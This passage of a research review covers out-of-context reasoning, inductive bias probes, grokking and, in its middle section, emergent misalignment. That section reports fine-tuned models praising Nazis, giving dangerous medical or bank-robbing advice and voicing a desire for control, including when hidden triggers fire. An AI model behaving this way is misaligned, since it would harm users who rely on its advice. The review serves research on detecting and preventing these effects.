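Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, offer an explanation for many results of this kind. They studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, and found that it often has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's activations, whatever the input. The vector pushes the model towards a general concept, which helps on the training task but also changes answers on other tasks that involve the concept. They could produce the same generalisation by training a vector directly,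 without changing the weights.

On this account, the inference is simpler than it looks, but it still depends on the model having concepts. A single vector can change the answers to many different questions only if the model already has a representation that it uses to answer all of them. Success on a fine-tuning test is therefore better evidence of what the model had learned before the experiment than of what it learned during it. The inductive bias probe, which tests whether a model has learned the law behind its data, uses fine-tuning for the same reason.

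### From insecure code to harmful advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with human values or with what the developers intended.

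Betley and colleagues also ran a control experiment in which the answers still contained insecure code, but the user asked for it for teaching purposes. They found no emergent misalignment in models trained on this data. If the models had merely associated bad code with bad answers, the stated purpose should have made little difference. But in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 became significantly misaligned after the same training when the test prompts also mentioned an educational purpose, so the original tests had missed part of the effect.

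Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested why an innocent context helps. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removed it for the test. This greatly reduced the misalignment, while the models still learned to write insecure code. They argue that the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, so training does less to change how the model behaves in general. A placebo instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors had no such effect.

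Bad advice on a narrow subject can cause broad misalignment, just as insecure code can. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause misalignment. Misalignment also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer and no examples of bad answers to imitate.

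To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations using a few features from a very large set. They trained it on activations from pretraining text so that its features would reflect what GPT-4o had learned before fine-tuning. They then looked for features that had become more active after training on bad advice, and steered the model with each one to see which affected its behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other strong features were related to sarcasm.

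In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. About a fifth of the features they had shortlisted could cause misalignment. Randomly chosen features that had also shifted during fine-tuning almost never did, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model.

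### A general trait or many surface associations

One reading of these results is that fine-tuning amplifies a general trait, such as the tendency to speak as a villain, which the model learned from stories and arguments in its pretraining data. A villain would write insecure code, so strengthening the trait improves performance on the training data and also changes the model's other behaviour. The rival reading is that fine-tuning shifts many associations at once, and that the bad behaviour spreads more to new prompts the more they resemble the training data.

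The main evidence for the second reading comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026). Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations for each of 822 test prompts were from its average activations for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the test prompts closer to that average drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. They calculated the correlations from averages of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which makes the relation look stronger than it would for single prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers were afterwards.

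Li and colleagues argue that if fine-tuning simply gave a model an evil persona, the model should act like one that has been told to be evil. When they instructed four models to be evil, the average correlation with distance was almost zero. But the correlation was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, and the Olmo figure is about the same as after fine-tuning. This comparison is therefore weaker evidence against a persona than it appears from the average.

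Their other experiments are harder to explain by a single trait. When they kept the content of the training data but changed its format, for example by turning medical advice into Python functions, the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from an Olmo model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. This raised the medical model's rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%. If both models had amplified the same trait in the same way, removing either direction should have lowered that rate.

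However, there is some evidence that fine-tuned versions of a model share internal mechanisms. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads in several such versions and found that three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in all of them. A head in the same location might still do different things in each version.

The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues support parts of both readings. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish recipes, 20% of the total, were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time by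 default, but 25% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

So a superficial cue can determine whether the model misbehaves, as the second reading predicts. But the misbehaviour it triggers is more general than the training data, because it is more extreme than anything in the recipes or the code. If the model had only learned to associate fish with poison, we would not expect it to behave badly in a conversation about boredom.

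Vetter and colleagues' work on training data also points to a combination. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on lightly cleaned versions of these documents did not reliably produce models that were misaligned but still coherent. When another model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, fine-tuning on those made up to 10.4% of a model's answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% for the same model when the questions and answers were based on random documents. The villainous content mattered, but only in a form like the assistant's own answers. Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style made the difference. They suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role rather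 than teaching the model a new one.

The evidence favours the view that fine-tuning amplifies general features the model already had, and that the strength of this effect depends on how closely the prompt resembles the training data. It offers little support for a single all-purpose evil persona, because different datasets produced different patterns of misbehaviour in the OpenAI study. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

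The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The rates depend on scores from another language model, and Li and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.60) between those scores and human ratings. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that using a different judge or threshold on the same answers can change the rates substantially. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six models showed significant misalignment after training on the harmful advice mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. The OpenAI study reported that about 120 examples of secure code almost completely undid the misalignment. But in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues found that such rapid recovery largely disappeared in their own experiments once they controlled for answer length.

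It is also unclear which concept the models are generalising. Tan and colleagues found that a model trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, became misaligned too, while training on popular tastes did not have this effect. Instructing the model to be a "malicious, evil assistant" during training also reduced this misalignment, although few people would call such tastes malicious. The model may group odd tastes with malice in a general category that differs somewhat from what people mean by "evil" or "toxic".

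## Testing whether a sequence model has learned the law behind its data

When GPT-3.5 inferred that "City 50337" was Paris, it already had a concept of Paris from pretraining. A model trained from scratch on one kind of sequence, such as the positions of planets, has only what it learned from predicting the next item, which may be less than the law behind the data. Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he had found that their orbits are ellipses, but this didn't help predict the paths of cannonballs. Newton's law of gravitation gives the same orbits and also applies to cannonballs and tides. A model that predicts orbits accurately could therefore have learned only the shape of the orbits, as Kepler had, or the law of gravitation.

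In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed a test to tell the difference, called an inductive bias probe. It looks only at how a model behaves after fine-tuning, unlike the probes described earlier, which are classifiers trained on activations.

### How the inductive bias probe works

The experimenter first postulates a world model, an account of the states and rules that generate the data. Formally, this is a set of states and a function φ that maps each input x to a state φ(x). In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa uses the example of a frog on a row of lily pads. The input is the list of the frog's moves so far (left, right or stay), and the state is the pad it is on.

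The experimenter then makes a small dataset in which the labels depend only on the state. In the simplest version, the experimenter labels each state 0 or 1 by coin flip, so two inputs in the same state always have the same label. The experimenter fine-tunes a copy of the model on this dataset and records its predictions for other inputs. Vafa and colleagues repeated this with 100 datasets of 100 examples each, starting from the original model every time.

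They don't score the predictions for accuracy, because a few examples leave many labels undetermined. They look at which inputs the model treats alike across all the datasets. If m(x) is a fine-tuned copy's prediction for input x, the two scores are:

- R-IB (respecting state) = the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′)
- D-IB (distinguishing state) = 1 − the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

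Suppose the frog starts on pad 1, and a faulty learner counts the frog's moves to the right but ignores its moves to the left. The table shows what this learner would predict for four inputs after training on each possible labelling of pads 2 and 3.

| Labels of pads 2 and 3 | right (pad 2) | right, right, left (pad 2) | right, right (pad 3) | right, stay, right (pad 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
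| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two pairs of inputs end on the same pad, which makes eight comparisons over the four rows. The predictions match in six of them, so R-IB is 6/8 = 0.75. Four pairs end on different pads, and their predictions match in 12 of 16 comparisons, so D-IB is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25.

A learner that kept track of the pads would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because coin flips give two pads the same label half the time. A learner that always answered 1 would also have an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0. One that guessed at random would have a D-IB of 0.5, but its R-IB would also be only 0.5. A high value on one score therefore means little without the other. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

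### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (an R² above 0.9999). Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating each planet's last position, which is already a fairly good prediction.

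In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These quantities are continuous, so Vafa and colleagues used a version of the probe in which the labels are simple numerical functions of the state. For each pair of inputs, they measured how far apart the model's two predictions were and compared that gap with the gap for an oracle, a learner that receives the true state. If the model extrapolated from the state, the two gaps would grow together. Instead, it often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

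They also tested whether the transformer could learn to predict gravitational force, which follows from the state by F = Gm₁m₂/r². After they fine-tuned it on 1% of the force vectors in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the data, to find the law its predictions implied. Each of five samples of solar systems gave a different nonsensical law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

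The safer conclusion is that the predictions don't follow any stable law; the network probably doesn't contain five laws of gravity. Symbolic regression has to return some formula, so if the predictions are bad, it may well fit a different odd formula to each sample.

The oracle also had an unfair advantage because it received the masses directly. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the transformer could barely infer the mass from the positions, even though the force is proportional to it. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and still got a wrong law (F ∝ m₁/eʳ). The test on our own solar system avoids this problem because they rescaled each planet's forces to a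 maximum of 1, which removes the planet's mass. The transformer only had to learn that the force points towards the sun and weakens with distance, so its failure there is the most convincing evidence.

### Lily pads and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues also tested models on the lily-pad problem, with two to five positions. Models had a good inductive bias towards the true position when there were two or three, but it weakened as the number grew. The transformer consistently did worse than the other four designs they tested, an RNN, an LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2, which all carry a running summary of the past from step to step.

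In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap. The models trained on lists of moves and never received the state, which in Othello is the arrangement of discs on the board. After the transformer trained on 20 million games, its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues compared each trained network with an untrained one, which was fine-tuned from random weights. They also fine-tuned the networks on larger datasets for three new tasks that depend on the board. The table's last column gives the accuracy on one of these tasks, judging which colour has more discs.

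| Network | R-IB, untrained → trained | D-IB, untrained → trained | Accuracy on the disc task, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 | 75.5% → 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 | 78.6% → 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 | 75.4% → 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 | 81.6% → 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 | 82.1% → 97.0% |

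Training on 20 million games did not improve the transformer's probe scores; its R-IB stayed about the same and its D-IB fell. Yet its accuracy on the disc task rose by 20 percentage points, the largest gain of any network. Training on the game improved every network on all three tasks, so the networks must have learned something useful about the board that the probe does not detect.

One possible reason is that the probe labels boards at random. Two boards that differ by a single disc get unrelated labels, although the answer to "which colour has more discs?" is nearly always the same for both. A network that represents the board square by square would tend to treat similar boards alike, which lowers its D-IB but helps on the disc task. This can't explain the transformer's imperfect R-IB, though, because that score compares different sequences of moves that lead to the same board.

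Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with a better inductive bias also transfer better. They combined the two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and reported correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 with performance on the new tasks, but without giving their signs. Recomputing the correlations from the published scores for all ten networks gives the same magnitudes, but the correlation with accuracy is negative on all three tasks, which is the opposite of what they argue. Much of this is due to the untrained RNN, which was among the least accurate networks. Its D-IB of 0.990 raises its ratio to about 23, while no other network's exceeds 5. R-IB alone does correlate positively with accuracy, at roughly 0.5 to 0.8, so it gives the claim some support, but the combined ratio gives none.

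If the networks don't group games by board, they may group them more coarsely, by which next moves are legal. Different boards can have the same legal moves, and a network that only has to predict the next move doesn't need to tell those boards apart. Vafa and colleagues calculated D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The transformer scored 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed, so it was more likely to confuse boards with the same legal moves. The other four networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, the boards it got wrong often still had the correct set of legal moves.

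Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced this pattern to the training signal. In their Othello transformer, the error on the next move directly encouraged the network to represent squares that affect that move, but had no clear effect on how it represented the others. The network still learned something about the other squares because attention heads can use the information when predicting later moves. The same weights also operate at every point in the game, so a computation that is useful at one move also runs at others. The network therefore represents the full board, but less reliably for squares that don't affect the next move.

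Researchers have also read the board state from such networks' activations and edited it there, which would be hard to explain if the networks didn't represent the board at all. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a transformer on ordinary Othello and a version in which the names of the moves were scrambled. After a rotation, the directions that represented the board in the two games had a similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The network had therefore learned a structure that doesn't depend on what the moves are called. But it learned both versions from millions of games, whereas the inductive bias probe allows only 100 examples.

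### Ellipses instead of forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure on orbits partly to the 7,000 bins. At the start of training, each bin is represented by an unrelated list of random numbers, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. The direction in its lists that best matched the true coordinate had an R² of only about 0.86, and points along a circular orbit fell into four fuzzy clusters with little fine detail. Without accurate distances, the network can hardly compute a force that depends on the square of the distance.

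To see what makes a good spatial map, they trained small transformers on points along a sine wave, with D training tokens and V bins. The error of the map followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

By this formula, ten times as many bins would need about 14 times as much data to keep the map equally good. In larger runs with 7,000 bins, extra data eventually helped less than the formula suggests.

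A network that receives the coordinates as ordinary numbers doesn't have to learn a map. But its small errors add up when it feeds its predictions back in as inputs, and in early runs it often predicted that planets would fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to handle imperfect inputs. With the best amount of noise, it predicted better than the binned version at every training set size. Without noise, it could do worse than binning when there was a lot of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better.

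They then used linear probes to find out what the new networks represented. When a network could use the last 100 positions, its activations encoded the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two, its activations encoded the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. Intermediate window lengths gave results in between.

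There is a simple reason why two positions favour forces. If r(t) is the planet's position, a(t) its acceleration and Δt a short time step, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions therefore has to compute something close to the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. In these simulations, the sun's mass was the same for every orbit, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's current position. Vafa and colleagues used a harder problem, in which the masses varied.

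An R² of about 0.9 for force may not reflect much learning. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that in six untrained video-prediction networks, functions of the internal state already correlated with a pendulum's energy at up to 0.908. The rise to 0.999 with the shorter window is better evidence of learning, but a linear probe can't show that the network uses the force it encodes. Liu and colleagues also didn't run the inductive bias probe on their networks, so it is still unclear whether the short-window network could learn to predict forces from a few examples, which was the original test.

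Their results change what a failure on that test means. A poor score shows that the network doesn't readily extrapolate in the way the experimenter postulated, but the network could still represent its data coherently in other terms. For example, a planet's ellipse, its position on that ellipse and the sun's mass together determine its velocity, so a Keplerian network may have much of the information in the Newtonian state. But a quantity that is simple in Newton's variables can be complicated in Kepler's, and the network may then fail to learn it from 100 examples.

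### Architecture and the goal of prediction

Liu and colleagues showed that architecture matters by shortening the network's window, which changed what it represented even though it still had to predict the next position. But the long-window network made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. A developer who chose by prediction error would therefore pick the long-window network, which fits Keplerian ellipses instead of computing Newtonian forces. Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that several world models can do equally well when there is only one task. He suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, where fitting a curve fails but Newton's laws still apply.

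The other experiments also suggest that both architecture and training goal matter. On the lily pads, all five designs had the same training goal, so the transformer's lower scores point to its architecture. It can look up any earlier move and does not have to keep a running record of the frog's position. In Othello, all five designs tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves, which suggests that the goal of predicting the next move causes the confusion.

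In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with the same architecture but different goals on taxi routes through Manhattan. One was trained to predict the next turn, as usual, while another also had to predict its own next internal state. Both always chose a legal turn when given the correct route so far. To test whether the models treated the same place alike however they reached it, Teoh and colleagues gave them pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The standard model continued both routes identically in 65% of cases and the modified model in 71%. When random detours interrupted the journey, 85% of the standard model's routes were valid, compared with 95% of the modified model's.

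A third model, trained to predict several turns ahead, also reached 95% with detours but continued the paired routes identically only 64% of the time. So changing the training goal can make a model more robust to detours without making it better at identifying when two routes lead to the same place. Even the best model fell well short of the 100% that a true street map would score on both tests.

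### From small models to large language models

These small networks show that near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge of the underlying law. Their size doesn't affect that conclusion, but they don't show how often large language models fail in this way. A language model learns from many kinds of text, including physics textbooks and programs that simulate orbits. This variety should help if Liu is right about varied tasks. That would also fit with GPT-3.5's success at identifying simple functions, which were probably in its pretraining data.

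Vafa and colleagues ran a small experiment on the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the data in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor.

Newton's law almost certainly appeared many times in these models' training data. But the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and didn't mention force, so the models had to identify which law applied and then carry out hundreds of calculations. The experiment doesn't show which step failed, and naming the quantity in the prompt would help to find out. All three models date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

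## Following networks through training: from memorised answers to general rules

The tests described so far mostly examine a network after its training has ended. Researchers can also save copies of the network, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and measure each one. If a network reproduces its training answers long before it can solve new cases, researchers can use the checkpoints to find when it gained that ability, and may be able to tell from its weights what changed.

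### Grokking in modular addition

The best-known example is grokking, a delayed jump from fitting only the training data to generalising to unseen data. Power, Burda and colleagues trained networks on small sets of computer-generated problems in *Grokking* (2022). Some networks went from guessing on unseen problems to answering all of them correctly, well after they had fitted the training set. This took more training on smaller datasets.

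Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. Its task was addition modulo 113, in which numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network, a one-layer transformer, on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

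Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Similarity between pairs can't easily explain the rise, because two sums that differ in only one number, such as 3 + 5 and 3 + 6, never have the same answer. If the network had learned only that order doesn't matter, it could copy the answer to 3 + 5 from 5 + 3, but only about 30% of the test pairs appear in reverse in the training data, so it must have found something more general.

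### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into rotations. A number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1, the numbers 0 to 112 go once around a circle, and at frequency 2 they go around twice. Angles start again after a full turn just as the numbers start again after 112, so adding the angles for a and b gives the angle for their sum modulo 113.

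The computation has four steps:

1. The network converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), using identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals 1 if c is correct and is lower otherwise.
4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total is its answer.

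In a smaller example, modulo 7, the answer to 3 + 5 is 1. With frequencies 1 and 2, the candidate answers get these scores:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

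One frequency would be enough to give the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. Modulo 113, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.998. Wrong answers that score high at one frequency tend to score low at another, so extra frequencies widen the gap. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

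Wave-like patterns in the weights might have been a by-product of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation and measured the effect on the loss, the error score that training reduces. A network that gave every answer the same probability would have a loss of about 4.73.

- When they kept only the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.
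- When they removed those ten directions and kept everything else, the loss rose to 5.27.
- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.
- When they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with values from simple trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change.

The improvements are tiny in absolute terms because the loss was already almost zero. The rise in loss to 5.27 is much better evidence. Without the rotation algorithm, the network did worse than guessing, so it had apparently kept no look-up table that could produce the answers instead.

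### What changed before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they went back through the checkpoints to look for it, using two measures. Restricted loss, the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, indicates how well the rotation algorithm works alone. Excluded loss, the loss on the training data after removing those frequencies, indicates how well the network can do by memorisation. They used these measures to divide training into three phases.

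| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The circuit for addition, meaning the part of the network that carries out that computation, grew gradually over about 8,000 epochs. Test performance hardly changed during that time, presumably because the memorised solution was still producing wrong answers for unseen pairs. Test accuracy jumped only when the network lost the memorised solution. Someone who had tested the network on new sums at epoch 9,000 would have concluded that it had only memorised, although much of the general algorithm was already in its weights. Failure on new problems is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a network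 has not learned a general rule.

A researcher can compute these measures only after reverse-engineering the finished network, and the measures don't predict when the jump will come. In a self-review of his post on the same research, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda says that the small model and clean task made this case unusually easy to interpret, and that people often overrate the work.

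### Why weight decay favours the general solution

Both solutions answer every training question correctly, so it isn't obvious why a network would swap one for the other. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the swap to weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. With weight decay, training minimises

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

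where α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every answer is right, the network can lower its prediction loss by making the scores of the right answers larger, and this usually takes larger weights. The penalty pushes the other way. Training therefore favours whichever circuit produces large scores from small weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient one.

Which circuit needs less weight depends on the amount of training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that storing each pair takes 1 unit of weight and the rotation algorithm takes 1,000 units in total. Memorising needs less weight for 500 training pairs, but the algorithm needs much less for 3,800, because it handles each additional pair with no extra weight. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size. For a delay to occur, the network must also learn the general circuit more slowly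 than it memorises. In a simulation with two hard-coded circuits, test loss fell straight away when the network could learn both at the same speed, and never fell when the general circuit was less efficient.

The researchers tested the central assumption by training some networks on random labels, which allow only memorisation, and others on enough data to produce an almost purely general solution. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while the generalising networks did not.

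The researchers also used the theory to predict a new effect, which they called ungrokking. They took a network that answered every sum correctly and continued training it on a small subset of the same sums. When the subset was smaller than the critical size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, and the strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy. The new training data didn't contradict the rule, but the network lost it because it could store a short list of answers more efficiently than the rule.

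They also looked for semi-grokking, in which the two circuits are about equally efficient and the network ends up with a mixture of both. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six clearly ended this way, one of them with 83% test accuracy. This is weaker support for the theory than ungrokking, because the theory also allowed for one circuit to dominate completely.

The account is incomplete. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking can occur without weight decay, and suspect that the training algorithm itself similarly favours efficient circuits. The networks in Nanda's study, however, needed weight decay or another form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages overly complex solutions). Varma and colleagues also don't explain why networks learn the general circuit more slowly. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) describes several complementary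 explanations, including some that emphasise how the network forms representations and others that emphasise how large its weights are at the start.

The delay also disappears easily. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough training data, training and test loss fell together. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that the range of model sizes with consistent grokking narrows as the modulus grows. At moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no model size sampled produced a delay in all ten runs. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker there and needed a slightly non-standard setup. A network can therefore learn a general rule without a visible jump, so the absence of a jump is weak evidence that it has not learned one.

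### Whether different networks learn the same algorithm

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that networks could learn modular addition in two different ways, depending on how their attention worked. They named Nanda's algorithm the clock, because it adds angles. The alternative, the pizza, treats the two numbers as arrows from the centre of the circle and adds the arrows. The combined arrow points halfway between the two numbers, but it is short when they lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. That circle's frequency then contributes little, and the network has to rely on other frequencies for the answer. If similar networks solved such a simple task in unrelated ways, findings about one network would be a poor guide to others.

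McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two are versions of one method. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the only one in every group. In the example above, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, while frequency 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5, so only 1 is in both groups. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders after division by 7 and 13 identify any number from 0 to 90. The network's version is approximate, because its frequencies need not divide the modulus and its groups have no sharp boundaries.

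Their evidence comes from MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In many of these networks, they could replace the neurons' activity with fitted sine waves without reducing accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves than those of MLPs. The number of frequencies the networks used grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicted. The MLP with a single hidden layer and no trainable representation of the numbers was an exception and used nearly every possible frequency.

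In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared the shapes that groups of neurons form, including in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had released. In both, the inputs to the first MLP layer lay on the same kind of flat disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the pure clock does not arise naturally in practice.

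However, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied one of Zhong's measures for telling clocks from pizzas to networks trained on addition modulo 31. Zhong's team called a network a pizza if its value was below 0.6, but these networks all had values between 0.976 and 0.990. The two results needn't conflict, because Zhong's measure depends on the network's final scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at an early layer. Networks that start from the same disc could still differ later on.

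Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how finely one describes the algorithm. Researchers agree more widely that networks arrange the numbers in a circle, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this a robust regularity across studies. On all these accounts, the network has learned a rule that covers sums it has never seen. McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks learn other mathematical groups in a similar way, but so far their only evidence comes from modular addition and another team's earlier research on reordering lists.

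### Looking for grokking in language models

A language model usually trains on most of its text only about once, and that text covers thousands of subjects. It has no fixed set of questions to fit before it generalises, and nobody has set aside a matching test set. The arithmetic is different too, since ordinary sums don't wrap around as they do in modular addition, and a model that adds 47 and 38 need not use rotations.

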